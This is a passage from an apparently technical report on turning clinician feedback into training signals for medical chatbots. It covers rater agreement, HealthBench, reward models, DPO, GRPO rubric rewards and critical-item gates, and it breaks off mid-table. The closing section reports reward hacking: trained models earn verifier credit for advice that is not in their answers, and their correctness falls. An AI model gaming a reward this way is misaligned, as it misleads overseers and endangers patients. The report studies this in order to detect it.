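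Over-sampling distorts the statistics. If half the cases in a collection were emergencies, 90% of the alarms from the system in the first section would be correct, instead of about 15%. The developer has to record how heavily it sampled each kind of case and weight the results to match real frequencies. It also needs harmless cases that resemble the emergencies, such as chest pain that began on the stairs but came from a pulled muscle. Without them, a model can learn to recommend an ambulance whenever a patient mentions their chest.

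### Measuring agreement

Having two doctors judge the same cases independently shows how well one doctor's opinion represents the profession's. Suppose two doctors sort the same 100 messages. Each calls 30 of them emergencies, and they agree on 80 of the 100.

| | Doctor B: emergency | Doctor B: not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: emergency | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Doctor A: not an emergency | 10 | 60 | 70 |
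| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Two people who assigned labels at random, at the same rates, would agree on 58% of the messages (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the doctors cover:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

In the table, at least one doctor called 40 of the messages emergencies, but both doctors did so for only 20 of them, so 80% agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Raw agreement can mislead even more when emergencies are rarer. If each doctor had called 10 messages emergencies and they had still agreed on 80 of the 100, they would never have called the same message an emergency, and kappa would be about −0.11.

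### HealthBench

HealthBench is a test, but developers have since used its format to train models. *Medmarks* (2026) describes how OpenAI built HealthBench. Physicians listed realistic scenarios, and a language model turned most of them into conversations. OpenAI filtered the conversations for relevance, realism and consistency, and physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each one. The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries and covered 26 specialties.

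*ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. HealthDay's *OpenAI releases HealthBench dataset to test AI in health care* (2025) reported more than 57,000 criteria, presumably by counting a shared criterion each time it appears. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a rubric can subtract points for dangerous advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the criteria in that study described content to avoid.

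The physicians' work contains mistakes. *JHealthBench-L* reports that the Japanese reviewers flagged 67 items, and traces about a third of them to problems in the original criteria, including duplicates, contradictions and doubtful medical claims. In the screening case, two criteria worth seven points each rewarded the model for listing tests for other conditions, while four others penalised it for straying from the question. A model trained on that rubric would be rewarded and punished for the same sentence. *GAPS* (2025) objects more broadly that the physicians chose the criteria and weights without a visible rationale or a formal link to medical evidence. This makes the weights hard to challenge, though not necessarily wrong. A guideline would not always supply better ones, as the case of the woman on furosemide shows.

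OpenAI also had physicians grade model answers against 34 consensus criteria, which cover critical behaviours such as sending emergencies to hospital and had been validated by several physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments, in which 186 physicians decided whether a given answer met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Correcting for this gives a kappa a little under 0.4. OpenAI's researchers had reported lower raw agreement, 55% to 75%, probably because they calculated it differently.

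Individual strictness explained very little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and leaving out the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Emergency referrals were among the more contested subjects, and physicians disagreed in 25.8% of those cases.

Physicians disagreed more often when information was missing than when the medicine itself was uncertain. They split on 28.0% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, 13.4% of cases in which the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% of cases with neither kind of uncertainty. A developer who wants more agreement should therefore try adding the patient's age and medications to the case before replacing the physicians. The improvement will be limited, because missing information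 explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement and most of the rest remains unexplained.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from doctors disagreeing with themselves. No physician graded the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-reading breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time for one borderline diagnosis. It takes little effort to measure this by having the same raters repeat a few dozen cases some weeks later, but few developers report doing it.

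### HealthRubrics

*ClinAlign* built its dataset, HealthRubrics, from real people's questions. The researchers gathered 103,575 questions with paired answers from public sources such as Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies, and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical ones. Because they relied on what these sources contained, emergencies appear only as often as people trying out chatbots asked about them.

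Ordinary users had already voted on these pairs of answers, and the researchers then had three physicians vote on each pair. All three physicians chose the same answer in 55.2% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.47. Their votes matched the users' only 60% to 64% of the time. A developer who trains on users' votes is therefore training on a different judgment from the physicians', though users may be better judges of whether they understood an answer.

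GPT-5.1 was then shown which answer in each pair most of the physicians had preferred, and it drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for that pair. One physician marked errors, vague wording and missing checks, a second audited the changes, and the process was repeated until both accepted the rubric. They accepted 75.3% of the rubrics in the first round and all of them within three rounds. In total, 111 physicians took part, and the largest groups were from surgery and internal medicine.

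The whole effort took 632.2 hours at $24 an hour, or $15,172.80, which is only about 5.4 minutes and $2.16 per example. If the total includes the votes, each physician spent about a minute on each task. If it covers only the rubric reviews, each spent about two minutes. That is enough time to strike out a wrong criterion, but probably not to notice what a list of up to 20 plausible criteria leaves out, and the previous section's results suggest that omissions cause most of the harm. A developer copying the method could have physicians write rubrics from scratch for a hundred of the same cases, then count how many of the new criteria are missing from the corrected drafts.

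The drafting instructions also asked for criteria in positive form, which add points when met and never subtract them. A reply that sends the man to hospital but also recommends ibuprofen can miss the point for avoiding ibuprofen and still score well if it contains enough other good advice.

### OpenAI's physician programme

OpenAI runs the largest physician programme that any chatbot company has described in detail. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) reports that physicians had given feedback on the answers of OpenAI's models more than 600,000 times over two years, in 30 areas of focus. By June they had reviewed 700,000 answers, or about 2,700 per physician. OpenAI says the physicians shaped how urgently ChatGPT encourages people to see a clinician. In effect, they help set the ratio of missed emergencies to unnecessary visits for hundreds of millions of users. Neither of OpenAI's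 accounts gives that ratio or reports how often the physicians agreed with one another.

OpenAI's executives have said that physicians help to "train and evaluate" its health features, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Many of the physicians behind ChatGPT Health had also worked on HealthBench, an OpenAI spokesperson told Becker's for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. Using the same experts for training and testing is efficient, but if they share a habit, such as sending too few people to hospital, the model may learn it and the test will then score it as correct. A separate panel for testing would be a modest expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

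*HealthBench Professional* was built with more care for each case. It has only 525 cases, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated each rubric over three phases. Its scoring also corrects for answer length. GPT-5.4, in OpenAI's version for clinicians, scored 59.0, while physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

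Before releasing that version, OpenAI had doctors try it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work. The doctors rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, leaving about 28 that they did not. The true number of unsafe or inaccurate responses could be higher, since the doctors may have missed some errors.

### Combining several raters

Suppose a doctor reading a message recognises 80% of emergencies and wrongly marks 10% of harmless cases as emergencies. A developer can ask three such doctors and either follow the majority or treat a case as an emergency if any one of them does. If the doctors' mistakes are independent, a majority catches

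0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of emergencies. All three miss a case only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, so the rule that any one doctor suffices catches about 99%. The next table applies these rules to the same 1,000 people with chest tightness, with a missed heart attack again counting as 50 units of harm and an unnecessary visit as one.

| Rule | Heart attacks caught | False alarms | Units of harm |
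|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 16.0 | 98 | 298 |
| Majority of three | 17.9 | 27 | 131 |
| Any one of three | 19.8 | 266 | 274 |

The cautious rule catches two more heart attacks than the majority rule but adds 238 false alarms. It does less harm only if a missed heart attack is judged worse than about 124 unnecessary visits. A model trained on labels from either rule will tend to reproduce that rule's trade-off, so the developer should choose the rule using the ratio it has already recorded.

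These figures hold only if the doctors make their mistakes independently, which is rare when they have the same training and read the same few lines of text. Suppose one heart attack in ten looks like indigestion to every doctor. Each doctor still catches 80% overall, so each must catch about 89% of the other heart attacks. The majority then catches 87% and the cautious rule 90%, and adding more doctors cannot raise that above 90%. If the three doctors miss exactly the same heart attacks, every rule catches 80%.

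Agreement statistics cannot detect errors that all the doctors share. Doctors could have a kappa of 1 and still miss a fifth of all emergencies. Kaul and Khurshid accept that a group's consensus usually has a lower average error than its average member, but they point out that agreement has no strict relationship with the truth. Raters with different experience are more useful than additional raters with the same experience. For example, a nurse who has taken calls from people who thought their heart attack was indigestion may catch a case that three cardiologists miss.

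### Settling disagreements or keeping them

When doctors disagree, developers often either take a majority vote, as *ClinAlign* did for its preferences, or have the doctors discuss the case until they agree. The better choice depends on why they disagree. If one doctor overlooked that the patient takes blood thinners, discussion will correct the mistake, and there is no reason to train a model on it. The developer should still collect independent votes first, because a senior colleague can talk a junior one out of a correct answer.

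If doctors disagree because the message leaves out something important, discussion will only lead to an arbitrary choice. For example, one doctor might be imagining a fit 30-year-old and the other a 58-year-old smoker. The developer should add the missing fact or, if the real system would not have it either, treat asking for it as part of the right answer.

Some disagreements remain even when all the clinicians have noticed all the same facts. For example, one doctor would send home a patient with a 1% chance of a heart attack and another would not. They disagree about values, and a single "correct" label hides this. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of votes so that a tester can distinguish a model that is wrong from one whose answer matches that of a minority of physicians. The people who set the ratio can also use the votes to see how much room there is for reasonable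 disagreement.

Keeping each clinician's vote is of little use when only two clinicians grade a case. In HealthBench, 94.1% of the graded cases have two graders, so when graders disagree, there is usually no majority and no way to tell whether doctors in general disagree about the answer or one grader was tired. A developer could start with two graders per case and add three more if they disagree about something that could cause severe harm.

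### Diagnoses that nobody followed up

All of these methods assume that somebody could, in principle, recognise the right answer, but sometimes the information needed to do so does not exist. Suppose doctors at a clinic see the 1,000 people with chest tightness and perform as well as the alarm system in the first section. They send 116 for tests, which find 18 heart attacks, and send 884 home, including two who are having heart attacks. One of the two dies and the other recovers at a different hospital, but the clinic's records still list both as muscle strains.

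A rater who reviews those charts has no reason to mark either diagnosis as missed. The records list 18 heart attacks, so a model that copies the doctors exactly appears to catch all of them, when it really catches 18 of 20. If a better model also flags the other two people, those count as false alarms, so training on these labels would push it towards the doctors' mistake. More raters, better rubrics and careful adjudication would not change the result, because every rater would be reading the same incomplete charts.

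The remedy is to find out what happened to the people nobody tested. A small sample is not enough. If the clinic telephoned 100 of the 884 at random, it would have a 79% chance of reaching neither of the two. Linking the clinic's records to hospital admissions and death certificates checks everyone at once, but it requires legal agreements and delays the results by months, and it misses people who had a mild heart attack and never saw a doctor about it.

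## Turning clinician feedback into a training signal

Developers must convert clinicians' judgments into numbers before a model can learn from them, and the formula they choose determines how much each judgment counts. A panel may agree that a missed heart attack is as bad as 50 unnecessary visits, but several standard formulas don't preserve that ratio unless the developer builds it in.

### Classifiers

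A classifier that looks for heart attacks gives each patient a number p between 0 and 1. Developers train it by making a quantity called the loss as small as possible. In ordinary training, the loss is −log p for a patient who had a heart attack, which grows as p falls, and −log(1 − p) for a patient who did not. To make one mistake count for more than the other, the developer multiplies each loss by its cost:

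loss = −C_under × log p, if the patient had a heart attack

loss = −C_over × log(1 − p), if not

C_under and C_over are the harms of a missed emergency and an unnecessary visit, as before. If C_under is 50 and C_over is 1, a well-fitted classifier outputs p = 0.5 for patients whose true risk is 1 in 51. An alarm set at p = 0.5 therefore goes off at a true risk of about 2%, the same threshold this ratio gave earlier.

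The drawback is that p is no longer a probability. A doctor who reads 0.5 as an even chance of a heart attack will overestimate the risk about 25 times. The developer can convert the score back to the true risk, which is p / (p + 50 × (1 − p)). It is often simpler to train with the ordinary loss and set the alarm at 2%. This also lets a hospital change the ratio later without retraining.

Clinicians can also correct a classifier's labels so that the developer can retrain it, but the result depends on which cases they check. If they check only the 116 alarms from the system in the first section, they will correct the 98 false alarms but neither of the two missed heart attacks, so retraining on their corrections trains the classifier to raise fewer alarms. They also need to check a sample of the cases without an alarm, and each sampled case should have more weight in the loss so that cases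 without an alarm keep their true share of the total.

### Reward models

For a language model's replies, the usual way to turn pairwise preferences into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every reply y to a message x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

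P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The reward model is a language model altered to output the score r. Developers adjust its weights to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible under its scores, by minimising −log P(preferred reply beats rejected reply), averaged over all the comparisons.

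The fitted scores reflect how consistently raters prefer a reply, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 95% of doctors prefer a reply without spelling mistakes to the same reply with them. The fitted difference is log(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.9. If 75% prefer "call an ambulance" to "see a doctor today", it is only log 3, or 1.1. The reward model gives a larger reward for correct spelling than for recommending the ambulance. This could easily happen in practice, because the physicians who graded HealthBench disagreed in about a quarter of the cases on emergency referrals.

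If raters have said how serious each choice is, the developer can subtract a margin m from the difference inside the loss, which makes the model separate serious pairs more widely. A margin of 2 on the ambulance pair raises the fitted difference from 1.1 to about 2.7.

### Raising the reward without drifting too far

The developer then trains the main model to write replies that score highly. A reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those the raters saw, so the usual objective includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training maximises the average, over many messages and generated replies, of

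r(x, y) − β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y to message x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from that copy. If a reply has become 20 times as likely as at the start, the logarithm is about 3, so a β of 0.1 takes 0.3 off its reward. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, so developers call this a KL penalty.

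This objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal trained model gives each reply a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose 90% of the starting model's replies to the man with the tight chest recommend stretching and 10% recommend calling an ambulance, and the ambulance reply scores 2 points higher. With β at 1, the ideal trained model recommends the ambulance 45% of the time. That rises to 86% with β at 0.5 and to almost 100% with β at 0.1. The penalty preserves the starting model's dangerous advice along with its fluency, so a developer who finds that bad advice persists after training should check β before blaming the raters. Setting β too low risks reward hacking, in which the model gains reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure.

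Recent medical work gives the KL penalty little or no weight. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani et al., 2026) sets β at 0.0001 and uses a controller to adjust it during training. The published objective of *ConRub-Med* has no KL term and instead limits the effect of each update.

### Training on comparisons directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rearranging the exact solution above shows that r(x, y) equals β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that is the same for every reply to message x. That term cancels when one reply's score is subtracted from another's, so the developer can put the main model's own probabilities into the Bradley–Terry formula:

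loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here y_w is the reply the rater preferred, and y_l is the one they rejected. Minimising the loss makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO takes less computation than the two-stage method because the model does not generate new replies during training.

The DPO loss depends on the relative likelihood of the two replies, so it can fall even when the model gives the right advice less often. This happens, for example, if training makes the ambulance reply half as likely as before and the stretching reply a tenth as likely. The lost probability goes to other replies, which clinicians may never have compared. A developer who uses DPO should therefore periodically generate new replies to emergency messages and count how many make the referral.

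### Rubric rewards

With a rubric, the reward is the weight of the criteria that a reply meets, divided by the total weight:

R = (w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + … + w_n × s_n) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each s is 1 if the reply meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. The verifier, usually another language model, assigns each s because clinicians could not read the hundreds of thousands of replies a training run may produce.

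Developers often combine rubric rewards with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same message, commonly eight, and the verifier scores them all. Each reply then gets an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

R_i is the reward of reply i, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

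Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about severity. If four replies score 0.82 and four score 0.73, their advantages are about +0.94 and −0.94, the same as if the scores were 1 and 0. A group whose replies differ only in how politely they end therefore affects training as much as a group in which half the replies could kill the patient. The 50-to-1 ratio is lost in the same way when one message calls for an ambulance and another for a day's rest. The developer can restore the ratio by giving serious messages more weight in training, or the panel can apply it earlier, when deciding which messages require a referral.

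### An emergency averaged away

Suppose clinicians write a rubric for the man's message. It gives 10 points for "go to the emergency department now" and 5 points for each of nine less important items, such as telling him not to drive and asking which medicines he takes, for a total of 55 points. The model writes two kinds of reply.

| Reply | Points for the referral | Points for lesser items | Reward |
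|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits only the referral | 0 | 45 | 45/55 = 0.82 |
| B: makes the referral, omits three lesser items | 10 | 30 | 40/55 = 0.73 |

If half the replies in a group are like A and half like B, GRPO gives A an advantage of about +0.94 and trains the model to write more replies like it. The verifier may have marked every item correctly, and the clinicians gave the referral twice the weight of any other item. The harm comes from adding up the points, because three minor omissions lose more points than one omission that could be fatal.

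Published methods can have the same problem. Yang and colleagues weight all the selected criteria equally in training, so recognising a life-threatening condition counts as much as putting a clinical note in the standard format. They list the failure to capture severity as a limitation. *ConRub-Med* also weights its criteria equally and uses up to 12 per question. If a question had 12 criteria and one were the referral, a reply that met all the others would score 0.92 without it.

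### Giving the referral more weight

If the referral has weight w, reply A scores 45 / (w + 45) and reply B scores (w + 30) / (w + 45), so B scores higher when w is above 15. At a weight of 16, B scores 0.75 and A scores 0.74. That difference is enough for training to favor B in a group with only these two kinds of reply, because GRPO enlarges it.

If the referral has a weight of 16, a reply that includes it but misses four other items worth 20 points scores lower than a reply that misses only the referral. The weight w must exceed 45, the total for all the lesser items, for every reply with the referral to outscore every reply without it. At w = 46, a bare "go to the emergency department now" scores 0.51 and reply A scores 0.49.

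A weight this large distorts training while some replies still omit the referral. In a group where only some replies make the referral, whether a reply does so almost completely determines its advantage, and the model learns little about whether the man should drive. Once every reply in a group makes the referral, they all receive the same 46 points, which cancel out of the advantages. The advantages then depend on the items with smaller weights.

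The verifier can also undo the new weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies rubric scoring in general rather than in medicine, and defines a criterion's gain as its average score when a reply meets it minus its average score when a reply does not. A perfect verifier that answers only yes or no has a gain of 1. A criterion's influence on the average reward is its weight times its gain. In tests with a small verifier, the gains averaged 0.71 and varied considerably.

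Suppose the verifier often misjudges conditional advice such as "go to hospital if it gets worse", so the referral has a gain of 0.6, while the lesser items have gains of 0.95. A referral weight of 16 then has an effective value of 9.6, compared with 14.25 for three lesser items together. Training would still favour the dangerous reply on average unless the referral weight were raised to about 24.

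Fan and colleagues found that rescaling every criterion to the same gain made the results worse, even when they used the true labels. On one dataset, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the verifier's random errors. It is safer to have clinicians mark a sample of replies, measure the gain of the critical criteria, and reword any that the verifier grades inaccurately.

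### Gates for critical items

The other repair is a gate, which gives no reward at all when a critical item fails:

R_gated = g × R, where g = 1 if the reply meets every critical item and g = 0 otherwise

Reply A now scores 0 and reply B keeps its 0.73. No number of lesser items can make up for the missing referral, so the developer does not have to work out how much weight the referral needs. NOHARM's scoring uses the same rule.

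A gate provides the least training signal for the emergencies that the model handles worst. If all eight replies to a message omit the referral, they all score 0, their advantages are all 0, and the model learns nothing from that message. This happens 43% of the time if the model makes the referral in 10% of its replies, and 85% of the time if it does so in only 2%.

Multiplying the scores of failed replies by 0.2 instead of 0 avoids the tie and still ranks every referral first, since reply A would get 0.16 and a bare referral 0.18. But when every reply in a group fails, the model would learn to write more thorough replies that still leave the man at home. It is better to first train the model on clinicians' example answers to emergencies, until at least some of the eight replies make the referral, and then apply the full gate.

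Gates also magnify the verifier's mistakes, because wrongly failing a good reply on one critical item removes its whole reward. *ClinAlign* compared possible verifiers with GPT-4.1 on 11,446 judgments. The chosen verifier, Qwen3-32B, agreed with GPT-4.1 87.6% of the time, and a much smaller model agreed 76.4% of the time. Clinicians should therefore mark few items as critical. If a rubric had five critical items, and a good reply had an independent 80% chance of passing each, only about a third of good replies would get any reward. Natural candidates are the items in the top and bottom rows of the severity scale, severe harm if omitted and severe harm if done.

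Both repairs can cause over-triage, because the model gets a large reward for sending emergencies to hospital and loses little for sending everybody else. The rubrics for harmless look-alike cases therefore need to penalise unnecessary referrals, with the size of the penalty based on the recorded ratio.

*ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026), a Google method for training on simulated consultations, subtracts penalties from the reward instead of multiplying it by zero. A consultation earns up to 3 points for quality, including 1 point for management and two-thirds of a point for diagnosis. Under-triage, a missed warning sign or a contraindicated action each subtracts 3 points, enough to cancel a perfect score. Failed consultations can still receive different rewards, so the model can learn from a group in which every consultation fails. However, the total penalty is capped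 at 3 points, so a model that has already under-triaged a patient receives no further penalty for also recommending a contraindicated drug.

### Missing advice and wrong advice

A yes-or-no criterion gives missing advice and wrong advice the same score. If the criterion is "tells the patient not to take ibuprofen", a reply that doesn't mention ibuprofen and a reply that recommends it both score 0. *ConRub-Med* instead has the verifier mark the reply on each criterion as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), then averages the results. This raised the score on its main test, HealthBench Hard, from 32.7 to 36.4 out of 100.

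Averaging can still give replies of different quality the same score. A reply with two correct items and one wrong one scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or a third, the same as a reply with one correct item and two missing. The researchers therefore add a second step for groups in which all eight replies tie. They prompt the verifier to choose the better of two replies, based mainly on medical correctness, and use its choice in training only if it stays the same when the order of the replies is reversed. This step helps only with exact ties, so training still favors a dangerous reply that scores slightly higher than a safe one.

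### Rewarding the order of questions

Raters who judge one reply at a time rarely give a model credit for asking good questions. Preference learning from process feedback, a 2024 method, was an early attempt to correct this. It expressed doctors' diagnostic procedure as rules and used them to build preference data, so that a model could learn to ask about symptoms before naming a disease. A fixed order suits routine consultations better than emergencies, where a patient may need to be told to call an ambulance before being asked about family history.

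Liévin and colleagues reward the whole consultation instead. Their agent talks to a simulated patient for up to 60 turns, then records a diagnosis, an urgency level and a plan, and a model grades the result. In one scenario, a 33-year-old woman has swollen lips. Two weeks ago she started taking lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that can cause dangerous swelling, but she will name it only if the agent asks which drug she takes. If the agent accepts "a blood pressure pill" as an answer, it may well diagnose an allergy and lose the reward, so the training encourages it to ask for the drug's name.

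When the whole conversation gets a single score, the model can't tell which questions improved it, and this can encourage it to ask about everything. Without a penalty for length, the agent asked about exhaustive lists of symptoms. The researchers added a penalty that starts at 30 turns, but the median consultation still grew from about 18 turns to 23.

In the example with the swollen lips, the agent correctly files the case as an emergency after 16 turns, but tells the woman only that a provider will be with her shortly. That may be safe in a clinic where someone takes over immediately. A chatbot for people at home would need a reward for telling the patient to seek emergency care, and for doing so early in the conversation.

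### What the training has achieved

The main results come from four projects, all of which use GRPO. Scores are out of 100. HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 especially difficult HealthBench conversations.

| Project | Model trained | Clinicians' part in the training signal | Main result | Who marked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ClinAlign* | Qwen3-4B | Votes on 7,034 pairs of answers, edits to rubrics | HealthBench Hard: 5.2 before, 22.9 after | A model, using physicians' rubrics |
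| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | HealthBench rubrics, condensed into 29 reusable criteria | HealthBench data tasks: 34.5, against 32.1 with model-written rubrics | A model, using physicians' rubrics |
| *ConRub-Med* | Qwen3-4B | None in writing the rubrics | HealthBench Hard: 6.3 before, 39.0 after | A model, using physicians' rubrics |
| Liévin and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Indirect, through existing clinical assessment scales | Preferred to the untrained model in 87.6% of 97 pairs | Physicians |

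*ClinAlign* gives the most direct estimate of what physicians' editing adds, because the researchers trained the same model on the same questions with edited and unedited rubrics. GPT-5.1 drafted the rubrics from the physicians' votes. Training on these drafts raised the HealthBench Hard score from 5.2 to 21.2, and editing added another 1.7 points. On the full HealthBench, the drafts added 6.3 points and the editing another 4.1. On a separate test of safety and ethics, however, the model's score rose from 66.1 to 85.3 with the drafts but only to 81.7 with the edited rubrics. The scores come without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be chance. These results give little support to the idea that light editing by physicians makes a model safer.

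In the same project, the researchers tested whether imitation alone would be enough by training the model on 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench rubrics. The model's score rose from 41.3 to about 52 on the questions it had trained on, but showed no lasting improvement on new ones. The gains from rubric rewards carried over better to new questions.

In the Health-SCORE work, training with the condensed criteria also beat training with a single instruction to be helpful and follow the user's wishes, which scored 27.8. It beat training with model-written rubrics by only 2.4 points, on questions drawn from a pool of 477 conversations, and some of that advantage may come from overlap between training and testing. Two experts checked 500 of the assignments of rubric items to the condensed criteria, which Yang and colleagues say is 10% of the total. That implies about 5,000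 assignments, roughly the number of rubric items in all 477 conversations, including those held back for testing. Overlap is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because the condensed criteria also gave the best results on CSEDB, a Chinese test of safety and effectiveness that was not used to build them.

*ConRub-Med* scored far higher than *ClinAlign* on the same test, from a similar starting point and with no physicians writing or editing its rubrics. The project's two medical experts rated the criteria for 17 questions but did not rate the model's answers. Because the questions, scoring and length of training all differed, the comparison can't establish whether model-written rubrics work better than physician-edited ones. But the result shows that a developer can get a large HealthBench gain without new clinical judgment, so such a gain is poor evidence that clinicians shaped a model.

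The training also lowered the model's score on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, from 76.4 to 71.8, and its score for following precise instructions from 87.3 to 74.7. In an earlier version without the tie-breaking step, the instruction-following score fell to 44.4. The researchers credit the recovery to that step, but it supplied only 120 usable preferences in the whole run, and they trained each version only once, so another run might give a different result. A hospital that relies on exact instructions, such as "never recommend a dose", should test whether the model still follows them after any medical training.

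Only Liévin and colleagues had physicians compare answers from the model before and after training. The physicians did not know which model gave each answer, and the cases came from clinicians rather than from the generator used in training. The physicians preferred the trained model for completeness of information gathering in 90.7% of pairs. For safety of the management plan, they preferred the trained model in 42.3% of pairs and the untrained model in 3.1%, and saw no difference in the rest. This is the best evidence of the four that training improved something physicians care about, but the patients were simulated and the study did not compare the trained model with a doctor.

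The results for triage are weaker. A model graded the agent's answers on 200 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The share of answers that missed warning signs fell from 45.5% to 31.5% after training, but under-triage did not improve, with 8 cases before training and 9 after. The explicit penalty for under-triage applied only to scenarios of this kind, which made up about 2% of the training mix, so the agent may have encountered it too rarely to learn from it. With so few failures, the test could also have missed a real change in either direction.

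## Detecting when feedback training has made the system worse

During training on clinicians' feedback, the reward usually rises. The advice may be improving, but the model may instead be exploiting mistakes in the verifier, or the rubric may leave out something patients need. The reward curve looks the same in each case, so the developer has to test checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training) with measures that are not part of the reward.

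### Credit for advice that is not there

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far a model can exploit a verifier's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical questions with rubrics, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, a reference panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the trained model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's verdicts had no effect on the training.

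Before training, the two verifiers did not look very different. The weak one agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and the strong one on 92.1%. But training reinforces whatever the verifier credits, so if a certain kind of vague wording fools it, the model writes more of that wording. The researchers therefore looked only at criteria for which the model had begun to get credit since the previous check:

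exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

This rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak verifier but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The panel unanimously judged that, by the end of the weak-verifier run, most of what the model seemed to be learning was missing from its answers.

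A widening gap between the training verifier's reward and a better verifier's reward is the visible sign that training has made the system worse. The weak run also declined on HealthBench, where its score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 out of 100 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. Its training reward peaked at or near the end, so a developer who watched only that reward would have kept a late, worse checkpoint. The strong run reached 31.9 and stayed close to it.

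Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 mistaken credits into three kinds. The credits came from these runs and two similar runs on science questions. The examples in the table apply these kinds to the man with the tight chest and are not cases from the study.

| The verifier's mistake | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Tells him to call an ambulance and not to drive | "Call an ambulance." |
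| Reads in something unsaid | 34.6% | Says that this could be a heart attack | "Chest symptoms always deserve attention." |
| Accepts something related | 29.4% | Tells him to go to the emergency department now | "Arrange to see a cardiologist." |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the different kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better verifier therefore makes fewer mistakes of the same kinds, and clinicians can prevent some of them by putting only one requirement in each criterion. They should also read the verifier's instructions, which in this study did not require a reply to include every example listed after "such as" or "including". A reply that mentions only the door could therefore pass the criterion "Gives emergency instructions, such as calling an ambulance and unlocking the front door".

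The researchers repeated the weak run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem is not limited to the smallest model. However, all three models are small by current standards, and the researchers trained each version only once.

A developer who cannot afford a panel can use another measure from the same paper, the self-internalisation gap. The developer shows the model the rubric, has it write ten replies to each question, then calculates how likely the same model would be to write those replies without seeing the rubric:

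gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap measures how closely the model follows the rubric. It is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires. In the weak runs, it stopped closing partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked, so a developer tracking it would have known when to stop. However, it does not measure whether the rubric is good.

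### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

The strong verifier did not prevent that second problem. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the medical questions when it applied the rubrics, but it preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it judged without seeing a rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
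| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
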